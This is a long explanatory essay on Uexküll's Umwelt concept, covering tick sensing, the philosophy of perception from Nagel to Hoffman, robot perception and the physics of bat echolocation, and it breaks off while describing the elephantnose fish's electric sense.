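# Umwelt: How Sensors Shape the Things and Agents That Animals and Machines Pick Out

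## Uexküll's Umwelt and the question it raises about boundaries

*Umwelt* is the everyday German word for environment. In biology and philosophy, it means the part of the world that a given animal can sense and act on, organised by what matters to that animal. This narrower meaning comes from the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944). A dog and its owner can share a living room and still have different Umwelten. The dog hears whistles that the owner can't, and a wall of books is only an obstacle to it.

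Uexküll's idea raises the question of whether animals with different senses divide the same scene into the same things. A bat finds moths by listening for echoes of its own calls. A weakly electric fish detects nearby objects by how they distort the electric field it produces. Some machines also sense the world in ways unlike human vision. A lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser light, and a radio receiver with the right software can detect people by how their bodies disturb a signal. It is far from obvious that these animals and machines would all pick out the same objects, or that they would all distinguish the objects pursuing a goal from those only drifting in the same way.

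### Surroundings, cues and actions

Uexküll led the Institute for Environmental Research in Hamburg from 1925 to 1940. He wrote his best-known account of the theory, *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), for the general public. In an older English translation, *A Stroll Through the Worlds Of Animals and Men*, the reader blows an imaginary soap bubble around each animal in a flowering meadow, and the bubble holds everything that the animal can perceive. When the reader steps inside a bubble, many of the meadow's colours vanish, things that belonged together are no longer connected, and new connections appear.

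Uexküll calls the meadow as an onlooker describes it the *Umgebung*, or surroundings. An animal's Umwelt is a piece cut out of its surroundings. But he says the surroundings are themselves only the human Umwelt, so the onlooker's description is also partial. Philosophers still argue over whether this confines each animal to its own world, and mathematicians have since given Umwelt a formal definition.

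Each Umwelt consists of the *Merkwelt*, which is everything the animal perceives, and the *Wirkwelt*, which is everything it brings about by acting. Uexküll called the loop that joins them the functional cycle. Some property of an object stimulates a sense organ, and the animal responds with an action. The action changes the object or the animal's contact with it, which ends the original cue. For example, a bird sees a red berry and eats it, which removes the red it was responding to.

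For this to work, the object needs only one property that can serve as a cue, another that the animal can act on, and enough body to connect the two. The animal need not notice anything else about it. So an "object" in an animal's Umwelt may have far fewer properties than the object a person sees in the same place.

Uexküll would almost certainly have denied that a lidar has an Umwelt. He listed telescopes, microphones and radio sets as "perception tools", which extend the senses of whoever uses them, and he held that perceiving requires a subject. He argued for this partly by contrasting muscles with bells. A muscle responds to heat, acid, pressure and electric current in the same way, by contracting, whereas a bell tolls only if somebody swings it. This argument is weak, because a smoke alarm makes the same noise for a house fire, burnt toast and the test button, and nobody takes it for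 a subject. Whether a machine has anything that deserves to be called experience is a hard problem, but we can ask where a machine draws boundaries without solving it. It is enough that the machine registers some differences and misses others, and that what it does next depends on which ones it registers. In that looser sense, a machine can have an Umwelt.

### The tick, step by step

Uexküll's main example was the tick, because he thought its Umwelt was about as small as one could be. After mating, the female climbs to the tip of a twig. She has no eyes, so her skin's general sensitivity to light guides her up. She then waits there, possibly for a very long time.

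Uexküll held that the skin glands of all mammals give off butyric acid, a fatty acid with a rancid odour, and that this smell, the first cue, makes the tick let go and fall. If she happens to land on fur, the touch of the impact replaces the smell as her cue, and she runs about among the hairs until she reaches a bare patch of skin. There warmth replaces touch, and she bores in and drinks. If she has missed and landed on something cold, she has to climb back up and begin again. Taste plays no part. When experimenters offered ticks other liquids behind an artificial membrane, the ticks drank any that were at the right temperature. After the one meal she drops off, lays her eggs and dies.

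Each action in the chain ends the cue that triggered it and puts the tick where she can detect the next one. A mammal gives off hundreds of signals, but in Uexküll's account the tick responds to only three. He saw this poverty as an advantage, since an animal with three cues and three responses has few ways to go wrong.

Uexküll thought that a mammal could be one thing for the tick. He compared the tick with the sea urchin, whose spines and pincers each respond on their own, with no centre to connect them, so chemical and pressure cues from the same starfish are never combined. The tick's three cues all run to a common organ in its nervous system, where he supposed they could form a single unit, "prey". But he reported no experiment on this, and the tick's behaviour does not require it. The tick meets smell, hair and warm skin in a useful order because one body carries all three, so a tick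 with three separate reflexes and no notion of prey would do exactly the same things. An onlooker therefore cannot tell from the tick's success whether it registers that the cues belong to one animal or merely benefits from the fact that they do.

### What later biology changed

Uexküll believed that recent research had made the picture of the tick's life virtually complete. But when the neuroscientist Carola Städele reviewed the literature, she discovered that almost nothing was known about how ticks find their targets, according to The Transmitter's *Spying on the secret sensory world of ticks*.

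Uexküll's claim that the tick drops from a branch has held up worst. The US National Park Service says ticks cannot jump, fly or fall from trees. Deer ticks usually wait no more than 18 to 24 inches above the ground and board a host only by direct contact, according to *Lyme Disease*, a page from Albany County's health department. Dryden, a parasitologist at Kansas State University, describes how ticks actually find a host, a behavior biologists call questing. The tick climbs a grass stem or low shrub, anchors itself with its hind legs, waves its front legs in the air and grabs whatever brushes past. Uexküll was half right, since he allowed that larger animals might brush the tick off its perch.

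Those waving front legs carry Haller's organ, a cluster of sensors with no counterpart outside the group that includes ticks and mites. Carr and Salgado (2019), in *Ticks home in on body heat*, showed that at least two American species, the lone star tick and the American dog tick, sense warmth from a distance. Uexküll had treated warmth as a cue that the tick meets only after landing. Carr and Salgado released ticks in the middle of a box one metre long, with a plate near body temperature at one end and a plate at room temperature at the other, and the ticks walked to the warm end. The ticks lost this preference when the plates were covered with aluminium foil, which gets just as warm but radiates almost no heat, and also when wax blocked the opening of a small pit in Haller's organ. From the sensitivity they measured, Carr and Salgado calculated that a female lone star tick could detect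 an adult human up to four metres away under ideal conditions.

Earlier researchers wrongly concluded that ticks ignore radiant heat. They had wrapped a warm tube in foil and added a layer of cellophane, which they expected to radiate the heat. Carr and Salgado rebuilt the arrangement with water at 37 °C and used a thermal camera to measure the cellophane at 24.6 °C, which meant the ticks had had almost nothing to respond to. Researchers who map an animal's Umwelt have to choose the stimuli. A badly chosen stimulus gives the same result as a missing sense, so claims that an animal *cannot* detect something deserve more suspicion than claims that it can.

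Tick species also differ, so no single description of "the tick" fits them all. In *Behavior of Nymphs and Adults of the Black-Legged Tick Ixodes scapularis*, lone star ticks preferred to walk to a heating element at 32 °C, while black-legged ticks, the chief carriers of Lyme disease in North America, showed no preference. *A Field Study Examining the Attraction of Adult Dermacentor variabilis* notes that American dog ticks have simple eyes, though these do not seem to matter for finding hosts.

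Ticks do respond to a host's smell, but the skin glands are only one source of it. Ticks also start to forage in response to substances in a host's urine and breath, including carbon dioxide, according to *Synergistic attraction of Western black-legged ticks, Ixodes pacificus, to CO2*. Carbon dioxide seems to activate ticks as well as attract them, since Carr and Salgado had to breathe on theirs to get them questing before the heat tests. *The black-legged tick Ixodes scapularis detects CO2 without the Haller's organ* (Städele, 2024) contradicts the earlier view that ticks sense carbon dioxide with this foreleg organ. Städele exposed adult ticks to concentrations between 1 and 8 per cent, and the journal's video of the experiments includes ticks with wax-covered and with amputated forelegs. Vibration and a sudden fall in light can also set off questing in the European species *Ixodes ricinus*,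 so Uexküll's "blind and deaf" bandit is not entirely blind or deaf to an approaching animal.

Uexküll's account of the tick also needs correcting because static electricity may pull ticks onto hosts, perhaps without the ticks sensing it. Animals build up static charge as they move through vegetation, and England, Lihou and Robert (2023), in *Static electricity passively attracts ticks onto hosts*, tested whether this charge could pull a tick through the air. They put young *Ixodes ricinus*, each about a millimetre long, on a metal plate with a small electrode three millimetres above it. At 750 volts, a cautious estimate of the charge on a furry animal, 15 of 20 ticks flew up to the electrode, half of them in under a second. With the voltage off, none of 20 did. Positive and negative voltages worked equally well, which suggests that the field separates charges inside the tick's body and then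 pulls on them.

When England and colleagues went on to measure the minimum field needed, they used freshly dead ticks, and these rose too. So the crossing from grass to fur, which Uexküll described as an action triggered by a cue, can happen with no cue and no action. It belongs to the surroundings and, as far as anyone knows, to no part of the tick's Umwelt. (England and colleagues think that ticks might be able to feel the field as well, but they did not test it.)

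This evidence contradicts Uexküll's claim that the tick responds to just three signals in a strict order, but it still supports his idea of selection, since a tick responds to only a handful of the signals that come off a mammal. The heat sense also changes what a host could be for a tick. A smell on the air has no edges, whereas radiant heat that enters through a small opening comes from a particular direction. A lone star tick that walks towards a warm plate is responding to something at a distance, before touching it, which is much closer to picking out a body than anything Uexküll attributed to the tick.

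### One oak, many objects

Uexküll's other examples show that an Umwelt is not a list of sensors, though some show it better than others.

Uexküll's bees are among his weaker examples. Experimenters had found that bees prefer to land on open shapes such as stars and crosses and avoid closed ones such as circles and squares. Uexküll matched the shapes to the meadow, where open blossoms offer food and closed buds do not, and he drew the bee's meadow as a scatter of stars and circles. He thought the bee's need for food from flowers explained why it divides shapes this way. But a bee's eye might simply respond more strongly to broken outlines, whatever the bee needs. Uexküll knew of this possibility and called it irrelevant, but the landing experiments don't rule it out, so they can't settle whether the sensor or the need divides the shapes.

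Hermit crabs with the same senses treat the same kind of object, a sea anemone, as armour, a house or food, depending on what they need. Some of these crabs live in empty snail shells and carry anemones on top as protection against squid. When researchers removed one crab's anemones, it planted the next one it met on its shell. A second crab, which had lost its shell as well, tried unsuccessfully to crawl inside the anemone. A third kept both its shell and its anemone but went hungry for some time, and it began to eat the anemone it met.

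Uexküll's largest example is an oak. A forester sees a few cords of timber in it. A little girl sees a wicked face in the bark and is afraid. A fox with a den among the roots uses the tree as a roof, while an owl uses the branches as a sheltering wall and has nothing to do with the roots. An ant hunts in the furrows of the bark as if they were valleys, and the rest of the oak disappears for it. Bark beetles live and feed under the bark. A wasp drives its egg-laying tube through the wood to reach their larvae, so the wood is soft for the wasp, though it is hard for every other visitor.

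These visitors differ in where the relevant thing begins and ends, as well as in what they use the oak for. The fox's roof stops at the root system, and the ant's hunting ground is a surface with no inside. Uexküll remarked that anyone who added up all these properties would get chaos. Yet in the same passage he insisted that the oak is solidly put together in itself and carries all of those worlds, though none of its visitors can know it as it is. His example depends on someone identifying the roof, the wall and the hunting ground as parts of one tree, because otherwise the fox, the owl and the ant have nothing in common. But if the surroundings are just the human Umwelt, then "one oak" is a human way of drawing the boundary, and it is hard to see what justifies his claim that the oak is a unit in itself.

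Something that people count as one thing may also be two things to an animal. Uexküll described a hen that had hatched a clutch of white chicks from another breed, plus one black chick of her own. When the black chick peeped in distress she ran to help it, but when she then saw it among the white chicks she pecked at it. Uexküll concluded that she had never combined the sound and sight of the chick into one unit. But she may have recognised it as one chick and attacked it because it looked wrong. Behaviour like this is evidence of how an animal divides the world, but it is seldom conclusive.

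Uexküll explained the fit between animals and their worlds by a plan in nature, and he rejected Darwin's natural selection. He also applied the idea to politics in *Staatsbiologie* (1920), which described the state as an organism with its own anatomy and diseases. He corresponded with the racial theorist Houston Stewart Chamberlain, and in 1933 he signed the German professors' declaration of support for Hitler. Klinke (2023), in *Arguing With Jakob von Uexküll's Umwelten*, finds the same vision of an imposed harmony in his biology and his politics, though some admirers treat the politics as a lapse with no bearing on the biology. Uexküll's claim that animals respond to a narrow selection of cues does not require a plan in nature, because natural selection would produce the same result. There is no good reason to keep his belief that every animal fits its Umwelt with equal perfection, which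 does require such a plan.

### Bodies, agents and agreement

We need a few definitions to turn these examples into a question that evidence could settle. Suppose a woman is walking her dog down a street at dusk while a plastic bag tumbles ahead of them in the wind.

To *individuate* something is to treat it as one thing, distinct from others and the same over time. A passer-by individuates the dog by counting it separately from the woman and the lead, and by treating it as the same dog when it comes out from behind a parked van.

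An *agent* is a system that senses and acts so as to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The dog is trying to reach a lamp post, and if the lead stops it on one side, it goes round the other. The bag travels just as far, but when it hits a fence it stays there until the wind changes. This definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. It doesn't require the system to have a goal in mind, which matters here because Uexküll warned against reading goals into animals. In one experiment he described, a mother hen rushed towards the peeping of a chick she couldn't see, but ignored a tethered chick struggling in view under a glass bell that kept her from hearing its cries.

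An *agent boundary* is the line an observer draws between an agent and its surroundings. The obvious boundary for the dog is its skin. But if the woman is blind and the dog is her guide, someone predicting whether they will cross the road may do better to draw one boundary around the woman, the harness and the dog. The observer then counts one agent instead of two, although the bodies are the same.

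*Convergence* means that different observers arrive independently at the same categories or boundaries. If two people who grew up in the same town both report a woman, a dog and a bag, their agreement is weak evidence of convergence, because they learned the same words from the same sort of people. Agreement between a bat and a lidar would be stronger evidence, provided that nobody had trained the lidar's software on human labels.

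With these terms, the question about edges turns out to be three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Uexküll thought that different sensors do not always pick out the same bodies. He reported that a jackdaw cannot find a grasshopper sitting still in the grass, and snaps at it only when it hops. A person who has spotted the grasshopper can pick it out whether or not it moves.

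Observers with different sensors might agree completely about the bodies around them and still disagree about which ones are agents. Uexküll hung a sticky pea on a thread and swung it gently in front of a sunny window. Male flies dived at it and stuck, apparently having taken it for a female in flight. They never made that mistake when the pea hung still. The biologist and the flies had both picked out one small moving body, but only the flies treated it as a mate.

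The question is whether capable observers would eventually agree about boundaries if they could learn, move around, remember, build instruments and test their guesses, and had plenty of time. Flies at a window are poor evidence either way, because a disagreement at first glance might not outlast a week of experiments. Uexküll expected no agreement even among scientists. In his view, the physicist finds waves where the physiologist finds colours with laws of their own, and the nature behind both stays unknowable. Later research on his tick counts somewhat against him. Carr and Salgado cannot see body heat, but with a thermal camera, foil and wax they found what the tick responds to and which part of its foreleg senses it. The source was the same warm body that people see. This is only one case, however, and humans did all the checking.

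## Philosophical arguments: separate worlds or one world sensed differently

Uexküll doubted that even scientists would agree on how to divide up the world, and his reasons came from Immanuel Kant. Kant had argued that the human mind itself supplies space, time and causality, so people know things only as they appear within that framework, not as they are in themselves. *Kant's Transcendental Idealism Revamped in Biology* explains that Uexküll extended this argument to other animals. He reasoned roughly that a subject can experience only what its body and nervous system equip it to experience. Because animals differ in their equipment, each has a world of its own, and no subject, human or otherwise, can step outside its world to compare it with the things themselves. Feiten (2022), in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, adds that these worlds are both private and unique to each living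 subject, so even two ticks on the same twig would have separate worlds.

### The bat and the moth have to meet

Predation is an obvious objection to the idea that animals live in separate worlds. A hunting bat perceives a moth as a fluttering echo, and a moth with ears perceives the bat as a burst of ultrasound. Neither perceives the other as a zoologist would describe it, yet when the bat bites, both animals' worlds change at the same place and time. The simplest explanation is that they live in one world and sense different parts of it.

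Uexküll answered that nature's plan fits the separate worlds together. Tobias Cheung describes them as worlds without windows, which recalls Leibniz's view that God synchronised minds that never affect one another. But anyone who rejects the plan must also reject the windowless worlds, because only the plan could explain why the bat's meal in one world coincides with the moth's death in another.

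Uexküll's own research also poses a problem for him. According to Cheung, he believed that scientists could switch from one animal's perspective to another's by reconstructing how each animal is organised, though only in very general terms. If they can do that at all, animals' worlds are not completely closed to outsiders.

However, this objection shows only that the bat and the moth share causes, which they could do without sharing objects. A moth that dives whenever ultrasound gets loud enough doesn't need to pick out a bat as one body, and it may well dive when it hears jangling keys.

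### Nagel's bat

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that an organism is conscious if there is something that it is like to be that organism. To understand what it is like, one has to take up the organism's point of view, or one close to it, whereas science becomes objective by leaving particular points of view behind. Nagel therefore concluded that people could learn everything about a bat's brain and calls and still not know what sonar is like for the bat.

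Nagel accepted that bats can discriminate distance, size, shape, motion and texture by sonar about as well as people can by vision. He did not say that bats live among different things from us. He also imagined a Martian scientist without sight, who could never share the human visual idea of lightning but could still investigate lightning, because it exists independently of any observer's point of view. This is close to an argument for convergence, although Nagel assumed that the Martian would separate the lightning from the rest of the storm in the same way we do.

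Even Nagel's claim about experience, that bat sonar is unlike any human sense, is open to doubt. *Human Echolocation*, a chapter co-written by Michael Gordon, invites readers to hold the book in front of them and read a sentence aloud, then move the book away and keep talking, to find out whether they can hear the book and then the empty space where it was. If people can hear the size, shape and position of silent objects, sonar is less alien than Nagel supposed, and they hear the same book they see.

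### Akins and the instrument panel

In *What Is It Like to Be Boring and Myopic?* (1993), Kathleen Akins concluded that a bat probably does not use its sonar to represent objects such as trees, insects or other bats. *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*, a long critique, reconstructs her reasoning. Akins imagines a "wingflapper", a tiny pilot who flies the bat by reading dials for a target's range, its direction and the bat's own speed. The dials correspond to real areas of the bat's auditory cortex. She then argues that the bat needs no pilot. If a large looming echo can directly trigger a sharp upward turn, and other readings can trigger other stock movements, nothing in the bat has to combine the readings into a representation of a moth. She adds that the bat discards information as it closes in, until it has a precise range and probably little else.

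Only the first half of Akins's argument matters for boundaries, not her later suggestion that there may be nothing it is like to be a bat. The first half raises the same difficulty as Uexküll's tick, which would behave identically whether it had three separate reflexes or a notion of prey. Akins sets a demanding standard for representing an object. The animal must distinguish its own movement from the object's, keep the object in mind while not perceiving it, and tell one particular moth from another exactly like it.

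According to the critique, narrowly tuned nerve cells prove little, since human vision also relies on cells that respond only to edges or orientations, yet people see whole objects. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues its final attack calls or goes back one stage instead of restarting its search, as if it remembered that a moth was close. This requires little memory, because the whole chase takes about half a second. Some bats choose prey by its wingbeat rate and improve with training. When experimenters placed an obstacle in a flight corridor, bats changed their flight paths and calls, then settled down again, presumably once they had learned where it was. Akins's argument about sonar also leaves out the fact that bats have eyes.

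These findings make it unlikely that a bat has only a panel of dials, but they don't meet the last part of Akins's standard. A bat that keeps hunting after a near miss has kept track of *a* moth. The findings don't show whether it would notice if a second moth replaced the first.

Akins broadened her attack in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996). She argued that some senses are "narcissistic", meaning they respond to how things stand for the animal's own body, whereas philosophers tended to treat the senses as measuring instruments. Parchment (2016), in *Closing the Representational Gap*, summarises her main example, the skin's sense of temperature. If one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. The skin's cold receptors fire at similar rates near both ends of their range, so their firing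 doesn't rise and fall with the temperature. Cold also feels sharper on the head than on the feet, which makes sense for an animal that has to protect its brain. Akins distinguishes this work of guiding the body from what she calls the ontological project, conceiving of a stable world of lasting things, and doubts that the first explains the second.

But in the experiment with the two hands, the hands feel different temperatures but locate the water in the same place, so nobody concludes that there are two bowls of water. Finding an edge requires only detecting a difference, which a biased sensor can do. Parchment goes further than Akins and argues that if concepts depend on narcissistic senses, they must be narcissistic too. That doesn't follow, because people invented the thermometer even though their skin senses temperature unreliably.

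### A world with nothing in it but sound

Akins took her standard for objects from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In chapter 2 of *Individuals* (1959), he asked whether a being that could only hear would have any idea of things that go on existing when unperceived. People can hear that a car is to their left, but Strawson thought they can do so only because sounds correlate with what they perceive through their other senses. Wadle notes in *Restricted Auditory Aspatialism* that this dependence need not involve conscious inference. On Strawson's view, sounds without these correlations would have only pitch, loudness, timbre and an order in time.

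Suppose this listener hears a note, then silence, then an identical note. Is the second note the first one again, or a new one? In ordinary life, space helps answer such questions because it gives things a place to be while we don't perceive them. A kettle that you stop hearing when you go into the garden is still in the kitchen. *Sounds and Other Denizens of Time* (Santarcangelo and Terrone, 2015) calls this the "housing function" of space. A world of pure sound has no space where the note could be during the silence.

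Strawson's solution was a *master-sound*, which the listener hears all the time. It has its own timbre and a constant loudness, but its pitch varies, and the listener hears any other sound only when the master-sound is at or near that sound's pitch. Strawson compared it to the tuning knob of a radio. As the master-sound rises, one melody gives way to another. When it falls again, the first melody returns, perhaps several bars further on, which gives the listener a reason to think that the melody kept playing while it was unheard.

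Gareth Evans replied in *Things Without the Mind* (1980) that the master-sound explains how sounds come into and go out of hearing, but not how a sound can exist unheard. An unheard sound would have to keep its power to be heard, and that power needs a ground, just as sugar in a dry bowl is soluble because of how its molecules are arranged. Evans thought the ground would have to involve shape, size and position, and therefore matter that fills space.

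Strawson answered by describing a purely visual world, where patches of colour persist out of sight without any underlying matter. That doesn't help the listener, since patches of colour are already spread out in space. Santarcangelo and Terrone therefore turn to a suggestion late in *Individuals*, that each inhabitant of the sound world could have its own master-sound as a kind of audible body. Two inhabitants at about the same pitch would be in the same place. They conclude that lasting things need some structure in which to exist unperceived, and that space is only one such structure.

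If that is right, hearing alone could support lasting things, but perhaps not the same number of them. A pedestrian could count two ice-cream vans playing the same jingle in perfect unison at opposite ends of a street, because one is on the left and the other on the right. A listener in Strawson's world would hear one jingle. Santarcangelo and Terrone say such cases limit what the listener can know but leave the sound world itself intact. That is a fair defence of the sound world, but observers can draw boundaries only with what they can know, so a change of sensors would change the count here.

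No real animal is as badly off as this listener. A bat has two ears and can fly round to the other side.

### The interface theory

Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash argue that the perceiver constructs even bodies in space. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where a file's icon may be blue and rectangular although the file itself is neither. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits. The Psychonomic Society's *The Interface Theory of Perception* summarizes their claim that the objects we see, hear and touch do not exist independently of the mind that constructs them.

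Their argument is that natural selection favours perception that produces useful behaviour, and favours accuracy only so far as it helps. In their simulations, imaginary animals compete for resources. Each has a perceptual strategy, a rule that determines which sensation each state of the world produces, and it uses these sensations to choose among the resources. Animals that choose well leave more descendants. In *Interface theory of perception*, Hoffman and his co-authors ran these contests with various worlds and payoffs, and strategies tuned to payoff routinely beat strategies tuned to the true structure of the world.

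To see why, suppose food comes in ten levels of saltiness, of which levels 4 to 7 are healthy and the rest harmful, and an animal has just two sensations.

| Strategy | First sensation | Second sensation | Does it help the animal choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the amount of salt | Levels 1–5 (two healthy, three harmful) | Levels 6–10 (two healthy, three harmful) | No |
| Tuned to payoff | Levels 4–7 (all healthy) | Levels 1–3 and 8–10 (all harmful) | Yes |

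If more salt were always better, the two strategies could divide the scale at the same point, and neither would win. So the result depends partly on payoffs that peak in the middle of the scale.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* supports the theory with a theorem that the payoff strategy's advantage grows with the number of possible perceptions. However, the theorem's "truth" strategy is rather crude. It uses only the payoff of the single most likely state of the world, while the payoff strategy averages the payoff over every possible state. An animal that tracked how likely each state was could calculate the same average and choose just as well.

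Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, objects that the case against accurate perception rests on misapprehensions. The salt example suggests one way this could be true. A sensation that occurs when, and only when, the salt is between levels 4 and 7 is accurate about whether the salt is in that range, even though it groups the levels differently from a ruler.

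These contests are also limited as evidence about objects, because the programmer has already decided how many pieces of food there are. The strategies compete only over how to classify the food, not over where one piece ends and the next begins. So a contest could show that an animal's needs shape its categories without showing that they shape which objects it picks out.

Berke and colleagues (2022) dropped the assumption that an animal has one fixed goal. A person may want a stick as kindling one day and as a weapon the next, and the stick looks the same both times. In their simulations, each perceptual system likewise stayed the same when the goal changed. The best systems became more accurate as the number of independent goals increased, until the difference between an interface and an accurate picture disappeared. In the salt example, an animal that sometimes needs very salty food must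 be able to tell level 1 from level 10. This suggests that animals with many changing needs should agree more in what they perceive than animals with few, and that a tick, which has few needs, would be one of the least reliable guides to what the world is like.

### Whether a robot has an Umwelt

The roboticist Rodney Brooks applied Uexküll's word *Merkwelt*, the perceived half of an Umwelt, to machines. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he wrote that each kind of robot, with its own nonhuman sensors, would have its own Merkwelt. He complained that AI researchers gave their programs descriptions in which a person had already divided the scene into chairs and tables, so the programs avoided much of the hard part. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, collected drink cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so if a person handed it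 a can, it carried on as though it had found the can itself.

Claus Emmeche (2001) and Tom Ziemke and Noel Sharkey (2001) doubted that a machine like Herbert has an Umwelt in Uexküll's sense, and Uexküll would have doubted it too. An organism grows from a single cell and has to keep itself alive, so food and danger matter to it, whereas a robot is assembled from finished parts by engineers, and only they care whether it collects any cans. Even if they are right, Herbert still distinguished things that broke the beam from things that didn't.

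Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* proceeds without deciding whether agents live in separate worlds or sense one world differently. They define a *lifeworld* as an environment described through the customary activities that take place in it. They also take from the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon the idea that agents with different senses and actions face different tasks, even when their surroundings and goals are identical.

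Their hospital example shows how much a division can depend on habit. Nobody can see whether a tongue depressor is sterile, so staff treat it as clean if it is still in its wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin. A robot with excellent cameras but no knowledge of this custom would see every tongue depressor but miss the distinction that matters most in the room, though it might learn the custom by watching.

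### Different objects or different experiences

Nagel's argument concerns only experience, so it gives no reason to think that a bat divides the world into different objects than a person does. Akins's work on temperature concerns the accuracy of detail. The interface simulations and the hospital example show that observers can sort the same things into different categories. Uexküll's argument would make objects differ from one animal to the next only if each animal's world were sealed off from the others, and bats catch insects that people can also see, which is good evidence that these worlds aren't sealed.

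Strawson's imaginary listener is the only clear case in which different sensors yield a different number of things. Akins's bat would be a real case if its senses gave it only readings, like those on dials. Philosophical argument alone can't settle whether they do, but an experiment with two identical moths might.

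## What echolocation, electric senses and magnetic senses measure

Akins thought that sonar gives a bat a few readings, and that the bat probably doesn't pick out a moth. Whether she is right depends partly on how much information an echo contains. The same question arises for fish that sense electric fields, and for turtles and birds that sense the Earth's magnetic field. These animals' sense organs respond to only one or two physical quantities. If the animal picks out a body at all, its brain has to infer it from those quantities.

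### Echolocation

Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, and between a bat's call and the echo it covers the distance to the object twice, so:

distance = ½ × speed of sound × delay

An echo that returns after 10 milliseconds comes from an object about 1.7 metres away, and each further millisecond adds 17 centimetres. Some nerve cells in a bat's auditory cortex respond only to particular delays, and they are arranged in order of delay, forming something like a map of distance. As Heinrich and Wiegrebe (2013) point out in *Size Constancy in Bat Biosonar*, a bat registers distance directly, whereas an animal using sight has to infer it. Direction is harder for the bat because the inner ear sorts sound by frequency, while a retina preserves the layout of the scene. The bat's brain therefore has to compute where a sound came from.

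The loudness of an object's echo doesn't reliably indicate its size, because a small object nearby can return as much sound as a large one farther off. Sound spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so each doubling of the distance leaves a small object's echo with a quarter of its sound pressure. Air also absorbs ultrasound, especially at the highest frequencies. These losses limit bats to detecting insects over metres rather than tens of metres. At close range, echoes can return before the call ends. A bat that called for 3 milliseconds would still be calling when echoes arrived from anything nearer than about 50 centimetres, and bats shorten their calls as they approach.

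An object's shape affects the spectrum of its echo, meaning how the echo's energy is spread over frequencies. Suppose a beetle has two reflecting surfaces, one a centimetre behind the other. Their echoes return 58 microseconds apart, so they overlap, and the two waves reinforce at some frequencies and cancel at others. If both reflections are equally strong, the cancelled frequencies lie about 17 kilohertz apart, and a call that sweeps from 100 down to 45 kilohertz comes back with gaps near 94, 77 and 60 kilohertz. If the surfaces were two centimetres apart, the gaps would be half as far apart. The missing frequencies can therefore give a bat information about depth.

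Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues (2007), in *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats*, describe an object by its *impulse response*, the series of reflections that an infinitely short click would produce. The reflections from a larger object of the same shape are stronger, because its surfaces are larger, and more spread out in time, because its surfaces are farther apart. To recognise the same shape at different sizes, a bat has to allow for both changes.

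Firzlaff and colleagues tested whether bats can do this, using two simulated objects. Their equipment picked up a bat's call, added an object's reflections and played the result back as an echo. Each object consisted of 12 reflections with random spacing and various strengths. The two objects' echoes had very similar spectra, so the bats had to rely on how the reflections were arranged in time. Three pale spear-nosed bats, a tropical American species, learned to tell the objects apart. Then they occasionally heard versions scaled to between two-thirds and one and a half times the original size.

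One bat reliably matched all eight scaled versions to the right original, the second matched six, and the third only three. A computer model of the bat's ear, which compared the sounds directly, could not do the task reliably. This suggests that the bats' brains did more than match one sound to another.

Firzlaff and colleagues also recorded from 109 units, each a nerve cell or small group of cells, in the auditory cortex of four anaesthetised bats. They played echoes from 25 versions of each object, varying the strength and duration of the echo separately. Only five of the 25 versions were true enlargements or reductions. In the others, the object's depth and surface area had in effect changed out of proportion to each other. Among units with a clear preference, the largest group, with 62 units, followed the strength of the echo. Fourteen units responded best to the properly scaled versions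 of at least one object, whether the object was small or large.

Only one unit responded this way to both objects, so these are not general-purpose cells that correct for size. The statistical test used a one-in-twenty threshold, so chance alone could have produced about ten positive results among the 218 response patterns. The bats' choices are better evidence that they can recognise a shape regardless of its size.

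The same species did less well when the task was to judge size itself. Heinrich and Wiegrebe used food to train bats to choose the smaller of two virtual objects about two metres away, one filling an angle of 23 degrees and the other 34. In test trials, they moved the 23-degree object farther away and the other closer, until the one that filled the smaller angle was almost twice as wide as the other. A bat that combined angle with distance should have switched its choice. All three bats that completed the tests kept choosing the smaller angle, although a separate test showed that they could tell the distances apart.

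But the bats may have been able to work out the width even though they didn't use it. During training, the correct object had both the smaller angle and the smaller width, so the bats couldn't learn which of the two mattered. Heinrich and Wiegrebe themselves suggest that bats might judge width correctly for familiar objects that matter to them.

Wingbeats also reveal flying insects to bats. A wing returns a strong echo when its flat side faces the bat and a weak one when it is edge-on, so the echo gets louder and softer with each beat. The wing's movement also changes the echo's pitch. If a wing moves towards the bat at one metre per second, an 80-kilohertz call comes back almost 500 hertz higher. Horseshoe bats combine these changes in loudness and pitch to identify prey from different positions, according to *Electric-Color Sensing in Weakly Electric Fish* (Gottwald, Singh and colleagues,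 2018). Of everything in an echo, this pattern comes closest to marking out an agent, because leaves and stones don't beat at a steady rate, although a mechanical moth would.

An echo therefore contains much more than Akins's dials show. But Firzlaff and colleagues decided in advance which 12 reflections belonged together, so their bats never had to work out where one object ended and another began. In a real tree, two reflections a centimetre apart could come from one beetle or from two midges flying in line. The bat would have to keep listening to find out whether the reflections stayed together.

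Some differences do not show up in echoes at all. A printed page sounds the same as a blank one. A moth pressed flat against bark returns an echo that merges with the bark's, and a smooth surface at an angle sends the call off in another direction. (Bats also mistake smooth plates for water.)

### The active electric sense

Peters's elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, lives in murky rivers in Central and West Africa and hunts at night for small invertebrates buried in the riverbed. An organ near its tail, made of modified muscle cells, produces weak electric pulses. *The Schnauzenorgan-response of Gnathonemus petersii* reports that each pulse lasts about 0.4 milliseconds and that the fish produces three to eight pulses per second at rest, rising to as many as 100. Each pulse sets up an electric field in the water around the fish, and receptors in the skin measure the voltage. The receptors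 are densest on the head and on a movable chin appendage that the fish sweeps over the bottom.

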